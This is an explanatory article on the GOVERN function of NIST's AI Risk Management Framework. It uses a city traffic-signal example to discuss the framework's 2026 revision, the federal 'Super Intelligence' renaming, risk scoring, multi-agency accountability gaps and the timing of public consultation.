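# The GOVERN function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and whether a profile exists for smart cities or multi-agency deployments

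## What the framework is and where it stands in December 2026

GOVERN is one of four functions in the AI Risk Management Framework, which is published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under GOVERN, an organization should set policies for its AI, make people accountable for them, and engage with outside stakeholders. NIST lists no profile, or adaptation of the framework, for smart cities or for AI systems that several public agencies share.

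A smart city uses networked sensors and software to run services such as traffic signals, street lighting or parking. Some of that software is AI, and several departments, or a city and its county, can use the same stream of data. Officials therefore have good reason to look in the framework for guidance on sharing data.

### Origin and legal status

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes standards and measurement methods. It cannot fine a company over its AI or stop a city from buying a product. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein describes NIST's role in AI as developing voluntary standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks with outside parties.

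The instruction to write this particular framework came from Congress. NIST's *Executive Summary* of the document traces it to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as one division of a much larger law. (The legal database CounselStack dates that law to January 1, 2021, so some accounts give the later year.)

NIST began public work on the framework on July 29, 2021, with a request for information. According to the project timeline in NIST (2021), it then held a workshop in October, published a concept paper in December, and released a first draft and held another workshop in March 2022. A second draft followed, which participants discussed at a workshop in October 2022. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. More than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government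 contributed over those eighteen months, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page of NIST's AI Resource Center, though the count doesn't show whose comments changed the text.

NIST calls the framework "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic." The last two terms mean that it isn't written for any particular industry or use of AI. "Voluntary" means that no organization has to adopt it, and one that does can use only parts of it. A city council can still require its departments to follow the framework, and a buyer can require it in a contract. The obligation then comes from the council or the contract, and NIST doesn't enforce it.

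### How the framework is built

NIST gives several reasons why AI needs risk guidance beyond what exists for ordinary software. The data a system relies on can change over time, sometimes without warning, and affect how well it works. For example, a program that times traffic signals well may start to time them badly after a new bridge opens, even though its code hasn't changed. AI systems are also often used in settings so complex that failures are hard to notice. Results also depend on who operates the system and on the society around it.

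The framework's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include that program. It covers any engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Both chatbots and models that flag water pipes likely to burst meet this definition.

The first part of the framework explains how to think about risk and sets out what makes AI trustworthy. Trustworthy systems are:

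- valid and reliable;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
- protective of privacy;
- fair, with harmful biases under management.

The second part, which NIST calls the Core, contains the four functions. GOVERN sets an organization's policies, responsibilities and working habits for handling AI risk. MAP establishes what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could help or harm. MEASURE tests and tracks the risks identified in MAP. MANAGE ranks those risks and sets the response, which can include not using the system.

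In the traffic signal example, under GOVERN, the city decides who may approve such a system and who is responsible when it fails. Under MAP, its engineers write down which junctions the system will control and who depends on them, including ambulance crews. Under MEASURE, they compare waiting times before and after the system is installed, and across neighborhoods. If one neighborhood waits much longer, under MANAGE someone has to choose whether to adjust the system, accept the difference or switch back to fixed timers.

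NIST applies GOVERN to every stage of an organization's risk management, while the other three functions can apply to one system at one point in its life. A city can therefore do much of its GOVERN work once for all its systems. This assumes an organization with somebody in charge, which a system shared by a city police department, a county and a state transportation agency may lack.

Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, covers all 72 subcategories in a private cross-reference between the framework and another set of controls. Saxton paraphrases the first, GOVERN 1.1, as "understand, manage and document the legal and regulatory requirements for AI." This is an outcome, and the organization decides whether a city attorney, a technology office or a committee does the work.

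NIST also publishes a companion Playbook that suggests actions for each subcategory. The suggestions are voluntary too, and an organization can achieve the same outcome in other ways.

Two more terms recur throughout NIST's guidance. *AI actors* are "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle," a definition NIST borrows from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). For the traffic signals, they would include the vendor, the city's purchasing office, the engineers who run the system and whoever evaluates it. *Risk tolerance* is the amount and kind of risk that an organization is willing to accept. The framework sets no level, and two agencies can reasonably differ. A transportation department may accept a sensor that miscounts one car in twenty, while a police department that wants to use the same sensor for evidence probably should not.

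A *profile* adapts the framework's functions, categories and subcategories to a specific setting or application. NIST ties it to the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user." Because "user" is singular, the phrase fits one department more easily than three agencies with separate budgets. NIST released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

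### The revision

NIST describes version 1.0 of the framework as a "living document" and commits to reviewing it regularly. It is now revising the framework, partly in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, issued on July 23, 2025. By NIST's account, the tasks the plan gave it included removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

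How much of the text must change depends partly on how NIST interprets its instruction. GOVERN has a workforce category that names diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so at least that wording would have to go. The framework's summary is harder to judge because its wording is only loosely related to the listed phrases. It warns that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and includes the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm. NIST could read the instruction narrowly and keep such sentences, or broadly and cut them. Policies, accountability and outside engagement are not on the list of things to remove, which gives some reason to expect those parts of GOVERN to survive. NIST's notices don't give a date for the new version or describe any other changes.

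In August 2026, a year after the Action Plan, NIST's pages still described the framework as "being updated." No draft had appeared among NIST's announcements by early December. The agency was hardly idle in the meantime, and its publications in November all dealt with other subjects:

- On November 2 it announced the report of a workshop on managing AI incidents, which had drawn more than 400 participants in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) cites the Action Plan as its reason, and lists clearer coordination between developers, deployers and users among the work still to do.
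- On November 9 NIST (2026) released a draft catalog of attacks on AI systems and of defenses against them, with comments open until December 18.
- On November 24 it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Saxton, who last checked the cross-reference on November 10, was still using version 1.0. One practitioner's website is weak evidence of NIST's plans, but it is consistent with the other evidence. An organization adopting the framework now uses the January 2023 text, and would be wise to record the version because a revision could reword or renumber the subcategories its policies cite.

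### From "AI" to "SI"

The titles of those November publications use "SI" for "Super Intelligence," an abbreviation that was not in federal use three months earlier. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI." It applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits.

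The president had proposed the name at the United Nations about a week before. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence," and that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. According to Stanciuc's summary of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the objection to the old name is that it implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

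The order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, namely a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, reprints the statutory definition with "[Super]" in place of "artificial." A program that times traffic signals is therefore called SI in a federal report, although the same agency's report called it AI a year earlier.

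The legal definition of SI may also change. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition to Congress, and that period ended in late November. Only Congress can change the statute, and on December 6 Giella still cited the existing definition as the one the order relies on.

The framework keeps its old name because it predates the order. According to Wiley Rein, existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and other agency documents stay as they are unless an agency or Congress changes them separately. NIST has said that it is updating its communications, and its website uses both the old and new terms. The day after the order, a NIST topic page dating from 2017 had been retitled *Super intelligence* and linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework." Giella also found both terms on State Department and Department of Energy pages.

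States do not have to adopt the federal term, SI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. A California city that seeks federal money for a traffic system may therefore see SI in the grant announcement and AI in the state's rules. In *AI by any other name?*, a commentary for privacy and AI governance professionals, Dickey sees the practical problem as managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal or operational one. For example, a city's inventory of its AI systems should not omit a product just because the federal paperwork calls it SI.

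The order applies to whatever agencies write from now on, so a revised framework, or a profile that NIST drafts in 2027, could well have "SI" in its title. A search for a NIST profile for cities therefore needs to cover both names.

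## What GOVERN asks an organization to do

In NIST's *AI RMF Core*, the chapter of the framework on the four functions, GOVERN has six categories and 19 subcategories. In plain words, the outcomes are:

| Category | No. | What should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 1.1 | The organization understands the laws that apply to its AI, manages its compliance and keeps records. |
| | 1.2 | Its policies and procedures reflect the characteristics of trustworthy AI. |
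| | 1.3 | It has a way to decide how much risk management a system needs, given its risk tolerance. |
| | 1.4 | It runs risk management through transparent policies and controls that follow its priorities. |
| | 1.5 | It plans monitoring and regular reviews, and settles who does them and how often. |
| | 1.6 | It can inventory its AI systems, and funds that work according to its risk priorities. |
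| | 1.7 | It can retire AI systems without adding risk or losing trust. |
| Accountability | 2.1 | Staff know who handles which AI risks and whom to tell, and the organization has this in writing. |
| | 2.2 | Staff and partners receive training in AI risk. |
| | 2.3 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. |
| Workforce and oversight | 3.1 | A diverse team informs decisions about AI risk. |
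| | 3.2 | Policies distinguish the roles of people who work with AI from those of people who oversee it. |
| Culture | 4.1 | Policies encourage critical thinking and put safety first. |
| | 4.2 | Teams record the risks and possible impacts of their AI and tell others about them. |
| | 4.3 | The organization can test AI, identify incidents and share information. |
| Engagement | 5.1 | The organization collects, weighs and uses feedback from outside the team that built or deployed a system. |
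| | 5.2 | That team regularly builds feedback into the system once someone has ruled on it. |
| Third parties | 6.1 | Policies cover the risks that third parties bring, including infringement of their intellectual property. |
| | 6.2 | Contingency plans cover failures of high-risk data or AI from third parties. |

### What a city department would produce

For example, the transportation department that runs the traffic signal program would produce many documents to meet these outcomes. NIST's Playbook suggests what most of them should contain.

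GOVERN 1 calls for many of the documents. The department would begin with a list of the laws that apply to the program, and would probably want a city attorney to maintain it. NIST warns that some methods of reducing bias use demographic data and may conflict with laws against intentional discrimination. That could matter if the department retimes its signals because one neighborhood waits longer than others. The department would then write an AI policy, which should define its terms, set standards for testing, give staff a way to report serious concerns, and cover vendor products and systems already in use. It would also need a standard record for each system that lists whom to contact, why the department wanted the system, what data trained it, which alternatives staff considered, and which other systems feed it or depend on it.

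For GOVERN 1.5, the department would write a monitoring schedule and an incident response plan. NIST also suggests ways for people to contest a system's results and to opt out. It is hard to see how a driver would opt out of a traffic signal, but the suggestions are voluntary.

The inventory in 1.6 is a database of the organization's AI systems that one named person or team maintains. NIST would prefer it to include every system, and at a minimum the high-risk ones. Staff should be able to look up when a model was last updated or how many models the city is running. The procedure in 1.7 covers retiring a system. Before switching off the signal program, the department would check what else relies on its data, which records the law requires it to keep, and whether an investigator might need the old model later. It would then decide where to store the model and for how long.

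GOVERN 2 calls for a chart of responsibilities, a training plan and a named executive. NIST suggests keeping the people who test a system separate from those who build it, so that the testers can change the system's course. Engineers and auditors should get different training. The executive declares how much risk the organization will accept and gives staff the power and money to manage it. NIST also suggests that organizations record who is "ultimately responsible for the decisions of the AI" and whether this person knows the system's limits, so they would need to name a person rather than, for example, the transportation department.

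GOVERN 3 covers staffing and human oversight. For 3.1, the department would write a hiring and staffing policy that brings in people of different backgrounds and disciplines, and look for outside experts where its own staff lack the knowledge. For 3.2, it would write down who operates the signal program, who oversees it, and how skilled each must be. For example, the department might let an operator override the signals for a parade and have a supervisor review the overrides every month.

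The revision will probably change 3.1 more than 3.2. NIST has been instructed to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so it is likely to drop the category's heading and, in 3.1, the phrase "diverse team" and the mention of demographics. It could keep the references to disciplines, experience and expertise. Accessibility is in the heading but not in NIST's summary of its instructions, so it is less clear whether NIST will remove it. Nothing in 3.2 falls under the instruction. If NIST deletes the category, it could move 3.2 to GOVERN 2, which already deals with roles. The Playbook will change after the framework does, and some of its actions elsewhere in GOVERN may change too. One under 5.1, for example, mentions "historically excluded populations" and environmental concerns.

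For GOVERN 4, the department would produce an impact assessment, a testing procedure and an incident report form. The impact assessment describes whom the signal program might harm and can inform the decision to go ahead. NIST describes a practice in some industries called "three lines of defense," in which separate teams are responsible for development, risk management and auditing. It says this may be impractical for smaller organizations and suggests "effective challenge" as another way to build the same habits, in which experts with enough standing to change a design question it. A city with two signal engineers could ask a third from a neighboring city to question their design.

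GOVERN 5 requires a way to receive feedback and a procedure for ruling on it. The methods NIST lists range from bug bounties, which reward people for finding faults, to work with the communities a system may harm. Feedback under 5.2 must be "adjudicated", so somebody has to decide which complaints about waiting times will change the program before the engineers act on them.

The documents for GOVERN 6 are a vendor policy and a contingency plan. NIST suggests that the policy cover what the vendor discloses about its training data and assumptions, how the buyer tests the product, and whether it comes with clear instructions. It also suggests that the buyer consider a backup for vital systems. If the vendor's service fails at rush hour, the signals might fall back on fixed timers, and the incident plan would give the number to call.

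### The risk score

No department can examine every system as closely as its most dangerous one. Under 1.3, it needs a way to decide where to spend its effort, and the usual method in the Playbook is a score:

risk ≈ impact × likelihood

NIST provides the formula but no numbers. A city could, for example, rate impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiply the two ratings, and treat scores of 1 to 5 as green, 6 to 14 as amber and 15 to 25 as red.

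| Possible failure | Impact | Likelihood | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parking chatbot quotes the wrong price | 1 | 4 | 4 | Green |
| A model that schedules road repairs neglects one neighborhood | 3 | 3 | 9 | Amber |
| The signal program holds an ambulance at a red light | 5 | 3 | 15 | Red |

NIST suggests that higher-risk systems receive more oversight and more of the risk management budget. It also suggests policies for approving a system, approving it with conditions, or refusing it. In this city, a manager might approve green systems without anyone else's agreement. Amber systems might need an impact assessment and a review after six months, and red systems might need the responsible executive's signature. The city should also retire a system early if its risks are more than the staff can reasonably reduce.

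The method can underrate harms that are severe but unlikely. Suppose the city gives ambulance crews a device that turns signals green, and the likelihood of a delay falls from 3 to 1. The score drops to 5, and the signal program is now rated green, like the chatbot, but a delay could still kill someone. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls for "the most urgent prioritization" of risks of serious injury or death, with no exception for unlikely ones. A sensible city would therefore require a full review of any system with an impact of 5, whatever its score. NIST also writes that development and deployment should stop safely where severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present.

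Multiplying the impact and likelihood ratings produces a number that still rests on judgment. NIST accepts this to some extent, since it also allows organizations to combine the two without numbers. A common scale is useful mainly because people must then compare systems on the same terms.

### Why GOVERN normally comes first

The other three functions rely on decisions that people make under GOVERN. In MEASURE, for example, testers should show that a system's remaining risk is within the organization's tolerance, which they can't do if nobody has set a tolerance. In MAP, the organization defines how people will oversee a system "in accordance with organizational policies from the govern function." MAP also leads to a decision on whether to go ahead, and someone needs the authority to make it. This is why NIST calls GOVERN a cross-cutting function and expects most users to put its outcomes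 in place before they start MAP.

NIST also writes that the framework's actions are not a checklist, "nor are they necessarily an ordered set of steps." This is compatible with putting GOVERN first, because NIST says organizations can carry out the functions in any order "assuming a governance structure is in place."

Even so, an organization has to come back to GOVERN as it works through the other functions. Under GOVERN 1.3, the amount of risk management depends on the organization's risk tolerance, but the subcategory for determining and documenting that tolerance is in MAP. A city working on MAP might also discover that a hospital relies on the signals outside its entrance, and return to GOVERN to revise an impact scale that gave too little weight to emergencies. NIST expects organizations to go back in this way, and describes the whole process as iterative.

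A department can keep running an existing AI system while it works toward all 19 outcomes, since it can adopt the framework in parts. Naming the responsible executive and compiling the inventory look like good first steps, because most of the other documents need an owner and a list of systems to cover.

### Whether the text is specific enough to act on

When NIST released the framework, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. Others have since formed views on whether organizations can put the framework into practice.

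Two months after the framework's release, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, published a fairly favorable reading of it. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, Winters and Fergusson (2023) sorted 102 actions from the "Govern" part of NIST's guidance into five recommendations: to follow legal and industry standards, engage a diverse set of stakeholders and people whom AI affects, set clear standards for building and testing systems, keep policies consistent and current, and give staff the skills and resources to uphold them. They argued that the leading AI frameworks share many measures that companies could adopt and that legislators should require.

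Their lists also show that much of GOVERN concerns an organization's internal affairs. The group on policies has 37 actions and the one on building and testing has 26, while the group on stakeholders has 13. None of the 102 actions mentions another public agency. The count is out of date because the Playbook has changed. For example, it now suggests opt-out mechanisms, which aren't among the 102.

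A department still can't tell from a sorted list which action to take first, or how well it is doing. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (*Evolving AI Risk Management*, 2024) pointed out that NIST never meant the framework to provide either kind of guidance, although NIST had published ways to rate an organization's progress in cybersecurity and privacy. They wrote a questionnaire to fill the gap, with 60 statements under nine topics and a scoring guide. The statements describe actions that an evaluator can verify, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues caused by our AI systems." Earlier research on large companies gave them reason to prefer actions to principles. In 2022, before the framework came out, 76% of the companies reported some public commitment, specialist staff or similar engagement with AI ethics, but only 9% reported documenting their data and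 models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further. It argues that an organization can comply fully with the framework and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid, because NIST sets no thresholds or rules for deciding. In aviation, by comparison, regulators certify aircraft as airworthy and don't simply ask airlines to describe their risks. The paper describes the framework accurately, and NIST designed it this way on purpose. The Playbook does suggest that each organization write its own rules for approving or refusing a system. A city that does this will be able to decide, but a neighboring city with the same signal program could reach a different decision.

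Another possibility is that the wording is clear enough and the difficulty depends on who reads it. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested this with a simulation. They gave the framework to a language model, GPT-5.5, and had it play four roles at a consumer lender, from senior executive down to the person who runs the AI system. Each role faced three problems, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, with each of two kinds of AI, a model that scores loan risk and a language model assistant that helps staff assess applications. They ran each combination five times, and a language model scored the 120 responses.

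All 120 responses earned full marks for turning the framework into work suited to the role and for identifying who was responsible for what. They differed in whether the scorer judged that this work would reach someone with the power to act and that a decision would come back. All 30 of the senior executive's responses met the overall standard for useful governance, compared with 18 of 30 for the line executive, 6 for the middle manager and 3 for the system's owner. Only 22 of the 120 responses contained a plausible way to reduce risk, and 17 of those concerned the scoring model. The assistant was harder to govern because its risks depended on how staff came to rely on it.

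These results are suggestive at best. No real employees took part, the setting was a single industry, and the scoring method was exploratory. The scoring also created part of the gap between the roles, because it rewarded a connection to authority and executives have authority by definition. Still, anyone who has reported a fault and heard nothing back would recognize the problem. Simons and Broniatowski advise NIST to link each activity in its guidance to the decision it improves, the person who interprets the evidence, and the authority needed to act on it. For the signal program, the monitoring schedule would also need to include the name of the person who can switch the program off.

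### Who "the organization" is

The lender in that simulation at least had a senior executive at the top, and GOVERN is written as if its users do too. Thirteen of the 19 subcategories contain the word "organization" or "organizational," and GOVERN 2.3 refers to the "executive leadership of the organization," which implies there is only one. NIST also borrows a definition of risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk."

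*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) offers a similar reading, in which organizations build their governance around their own uses of AI, risk tolerances and lines of accountability. The paper counts this in NIST's favor because it leaves authority with those who deploy AI as well as the companies that develop the most advanced models. The approach also has a good practical basis, since accountability is clearest when one body has the budget, staff and power to stop a system.

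NIST writes that AI risks can "span organizations" and that all AI actors are jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is the right tool for a purpose. But no subcategory in GOVERN sets out a procedure for exercising this joint responsibility.

### Where another public agency might fit

Five GOVERN subcategories extend beyond an organization's own staff. Suppose a county ambulance service depends on the city's signal program to clear its routes. Each of the five arguably covers the county, even though it is neither the city's vendor in the usual sense nor a member of the public.

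GOVERN 2.2, which covers "partners," applies most naturally to multi-agency deployments. NIST's list of AI actors has no entry for partners, but a county with a data-sharing agreement would surely count as one in ordinary English. Under 2.2, the county gets training. In the Playbook, NIST also usefully suggests that organizations define "internal and external chains of accountability" for raising concerns, which could give a county dispatcher a named contact at the city.

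Under GOVERN 4.3, the city could tell the county about faults in the program. NIST mentions users and affected communities among those who might receive such reports, and the ambulance service is arguably both. But the subcategory doesn't specify which agency should respond to a fault.

The county also qualifies under 5.1, which covers people "external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system." The city's own fire department qualifies too, because it is outside that team. Both can give feedback, and the city decides how much weight to give it.

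GOVERN 6.1 and 6.2, which cover third parties, can apply to public agencies that work together, although most of the Playbook's advice on them concerns products from vendors. NIST defines third-party entities to include providers of data or services "for another organization," and doesn't require them to be businesses. If the county sends the locations of its ambulances to the signal program, it provides data to the city, and the city could be providing a service to the county. Each would then write a contingency plan for the other's failure, but nobody would have to check that the two plans work together.

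Another agency can therefore be a partner to train, a user to inform, a critic to listen to and a supplier whose risks must be managed, possibly all at once. None of these roles gives it a share in the decision to deploy the system or shut it down.

This could change the risk score. The city in the example gave a delayed ambulance an impact of 5. If it had weighed the delay against the time saved by thousands of drivers, it might have chosen 3, for a score of 9 and an amber rating. The ambulance service would still choose 5, for a score of 15 and a red rating for the same signals. The Playbook advises using uniform scales across "the organization's AI portfolio," which doesn't help when two organizations are involved. NIST warns that a third party's risk tolerance may differ from that of the organization using its technology, but GOVERN has no method for resolving the difference.

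NIST has a method for combining the risks of several organizations within one enterprise. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guideline from October, describes how component organizations record their technology risks in registers, which feed a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. Senior leaders oversee the process and provide the resources. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the NIST bulletin announcing the draft, lists "super intelligence" among the fields this kind of risk management covers. The method would suit a city's transportation, police and library departments because they answer to the same mayor or city manager.

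A city and a county have no such common superior. They could agree to create a joint board for the signal program and treat it as "the organization" wherever GOVERN uses the word, which the text does not prohibit. The two agencies would have to decide for themselves whose risk tolerance applies, who pays for the monitoring, and who has the authority to switch the signals back to fixed timers at any hour.

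## When GOVERN expects people to be consulted

GOVERN doesn't specify when an organization should consult people. If a city and a county created a joint board for their signal program, for example, the board would soon have to decide when to ask ambulance crews, bus operators and residents for their views. On the best reading of NIST's guidance as a whole, an organization should consult people before it decides whether to go ahead with a system, and regularly for as long as the system runs. But most of the support for this reading is in the Playbook and in MAP, so an organization could consult people much later and still claim to follow GOVERN.

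### What the framework's wording implies

GOVERN 5.1 covers collecting and using feedback from people outside the team that "developed or deployed" a system. Under 5.2, that team regularly works feedback into the system's "design and implementation." The word "regularly" is the only reference to time in either subcategory.

In GOVERN 5.1, the phrase "developed or deployed" defines who counts as an outsider and doesn't set when to consult them. NIST uses the same phrase in its introduction to MAP, where it recommends engaging people outside the team before the organization has decided whether to design the system. A transportation department that took the past tense to mean that consultation begins once a system exists might wait to open a comment form until the day its new signals go live.

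Two details in GOVERN 5 support consulting people early. The feedback in 5.1 is about "potential" impacts, and the feedback in 5.2 goes into a system's design, which is much easier to change before the system is built.

MAP 1.6 is a firmer example. Under it, the organization elicits a system's requirements from "relevant AI actors," and requirements normally come before a design. Residents could be among these actors, since NIST includes affected communities when it uses the same phrase in MEASURE and MANAGE. But the organization decides who is relevant, and it could consult only its own engineers.

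### The timeline in the Playbook

The Playbook is much clearer about timing, although it is only advice. NIST's *Govern*, the chapter on the function, says engagement "is best carried out from the very beginning of AI system commissioning" and continues to the end of the system's life. "Commissioning" must mean the start of the project here, not the final checks before equipment goes into service, as engineers often use the word. The next sentence suggests considering engagement "when beginning a project," and NIST also writes that engagement can help an organization decide whether to pursue a project.

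For GOVERN 4.1, NIST suggests involving the organization's own legal, compliance and risk management staff from the start of design. A city attorney could then warn the department about limits on keeping camera footage before it chooses a vendor. For GOVERN 4.2, NIST describes impact assessments done at the start and regularly afterward, because a system's goals and effects can change. These assessments can include the views of operators, users and communities that the system might affect.

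NIST's *Map* similarly advises organizations to set up their processes for engaging stakeholders "at the earliest stages of system formulation." It also suggests that outside parties such as community groups help consider preferable alternatives, including ones that don't use AI. For the signal program, the city might instead retime the lights by hand or add a turning lane. Once the city has signed a five-year contract, residents who would prefer the turning lane have little reason to comment.

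The table combines the two documents, in the order that NIST expects most organizations to follow.

| Stage | Framework | Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Before any particular system | The organization has policies on outside feedback (GOVERN 5.1). | The policies explain how staff will collect, evaluate and use it. |
| Start of the project | Relevant AI actors help to set the requirements (MAP 1.6). | Engagement begins, legal and risk staff join, and the team carries out a first impact assessment. |
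| First go/no-go decision, after MAP | The organization decides whether to design, develop or deploy the system. | The decision can take stakeholders' feedback into account. |
| Testing | The organization consults experts, users and affected communities "as necessary" (MEASURE 1.3). | AI actors have meaningful opportunities to comment on design and implementation. |
| Second decision | The organization decides whether development or deployment should proceed (MANAGE 1.1). | Policies allow the organization to approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse it. |
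| Operation | People can report problems and appeal results (MEASURE 3.3), and the organization regularly engages interested parties (MANAGE 4.2). | Engagement and impact assessments continue. |
| Retirement | The organization retires the system safely (GOVERN 1.7). | It considers the concerns of users and the community. |

Consultation matters most at the first go/no-go decision, when people's views can still stop the project or change its direction. The city can also stop at the second decision, but by then it has probably paid for design and testing, and people who have spent money on a project tend to want to finish it. Elsewhere in the Playbook, NIST suggests that independent testers may help counter this sunk cost fallacy.

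### How an organization could consult late

Suppose the city signs a contract for the signal program in March, switches it on in June and opens an online comment form in September. It has a written feedback policy, which fits the wording of 5.1. Its engineers meet monthly to act on complaints a manager has upheld, which satisfies 5.2 if a software update counts as design.

MAP wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Under MAP 5.1, the city estimates how likely and how large each impact is, using sources such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback "or other data," so it could rely on the vendor's figures from other cities. Under MAP 5.2, it needs practices and staff for regular engagement, and it has assigned an officer to the job. Under MEASURE 1.3, it should consult users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance," and the city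 sets that tolerance itself.

The city's claim is open to challenge because, by the end of MAP, an organization should have "sufficient contextual knowledge" of a system's impacts to make the first decision. A city that had never spoken to the ambulance service would struggle to show that it had this knowledge. But nobody is responsible for rejecting the claim, since the framework is voluntary and NIST invites readers of the Playbook to use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

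Leaving the timing open is reasonable. Holding a public meeting about every parking chatbot would waste people's time, and NIST expects engagement to vary with a system's risk and the makeup of the internal team. A team that includes a bus planner and an accessibility specialist may need less outside help than a team of two software engineers.

Some effects are also hard to predict. Residents can't report how long they wait at a junction until the signals are running, and NIST recommends engagement after deployment because outsiders may notice effects that the developers don't know about. This is a good reason to consult people again after launch, but not to skip the earlier consultation, when residents could have told the city that the junction is outside a school.

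### Participation washing

Even early consultation can be worthless. NIST warns that organizations often treat engagement as "a consultative practice," which may inadvertently lead to "participation washing." The Playbook doesn't define the term, but it usually means involving people for show, so that a decision appears to have their support even though they had little chance to change it.

For example, the city might hold a well-attended meeting before it buys the signal program, record 80 comments, and then sign the contract it had already negotiated. If its report to the council lists the meeting as evidence of public support, the residents have helped to legitimize a decision they didn't influence. The staff may have done this inadvertently, organizing the meeting in good faith and assuming that listening was enough.

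NIST suggests that an organization can reduce this risk by being transparent about the purpose and goal of the engagement. The city could state in its invitation which decisions are still open. "The council has not decided whether to buy this system" and "We have bought this system and want to know which junctions should come first" are both honest invitations. The second gives residents less say, but they can take that into account when deciding whether to attend.

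NIST recommends that staff with expertise in participatory practices and qualitative methods run the consultation and translate what they hear for technical audiences. A department with two signal engineers is unlikely to employ anyone with these skills and might have to borrow someone from the planning office. Without that help, a complaint that the crossing "feels unsafe" may never become a requirement for a longer pedestrian phase.

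A city can consult people meaningfully without doing everything they ask. Under the Playbook's advice on risk tolerance, go/no-go decisions can take feedback into account but remain independent of stakeholders' "vested financial or reputational interests." Stakeholders with such interests include the vendor and a shop owner who wants more traffic past the door.

### What NIST leaves out

The most obvious omission is a deadline. NIST doesn't require organizations to finish consultation before the first go/no-go decision or to repeat it every year.

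NIST also doesn't list people whom every organization must consult. The Playbook mentions several groups whose feedback deserves attention, including people with disabilities, older people and those with limited internet access. It treats the choice of whom to convene, and when, as an iterative process that depends on the system's purpose and level of risk. For the signal program, a city could reasonably choose a residents' association and a cycling group but overlook night-shift workers who cross the same roads.

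Organizations also have no duty to reply to the people they consult. Under GOVERN 5.2, somebody must rule on feedback before the team acts on it, but nobody has to report the decision to the resident who complained. The chapter on MAP comes closest to calling for a reply, with an optional documentation question about what perspectives stakeholders shared and how the team integrated them. NIST doesn't ask cities to publish their answers, but a city that did would give residents a way to check whether the meeting had mattered.

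Finally, neither GOVERN 5 nor the Playbook's advice on it mentions consulting another public agency. The Playbook refers to individuals, groups, community organizations and subject matter experts. It mentions regulators once, among the outsiders who might receive information about a system. The county ambulance service can qualify as an outsider under 5.1, but the city could wait until after launch to ask for its views, just as it could with residents. That would be too late for the county, which may need to buy equipment or retrain drivers before the signals change.

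There is some evidence that cities don't fill these gaps by themselves. *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (Sieber, 2026) found that local AI governance in Canada lacks civic participation and that federal and provincial policies have limited impact on municipalities. Canadian cities are outside NIST's jurisdiction, so this isn't a test of the framework, but it suggests that guidance from a higher level of government may not reach city governments.

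### Rules that attach duties to a date

Governments have also written binding rules on some of the same subjects. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has issued two memos with minimum practices for federal agencies' own use of AI. The memos don't bind cities, but a federal agency that doesn't follow the practices must stop using the AI in question.

The earlier memo, M-24-10, was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For AI that affects people's rights, agencies had to ask affected communities and the public for their views, from design through everyday use, according to Mondaq's *White House Finalizes AI Risk Management Standards for Federal Agencies*. They also had to seek views on how they were applying the minimum practices. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance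 Memo on the Government's Use of AI* adds that an agency should stop using a system if it concluded from the feedback that the system did more harm than good. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to end uses that broke the rules, a deadline Federal Budget IQ also reports.

On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which requires agencies to provide "an option for end users and the public to submit feedback" where appropriate. Agencies must still use the feedback to inform their decisions. But offering people a way to comment takes less effort than actively consulting them, and the new requirement has no matching instruction to stop if the feedback shows more harm than good.

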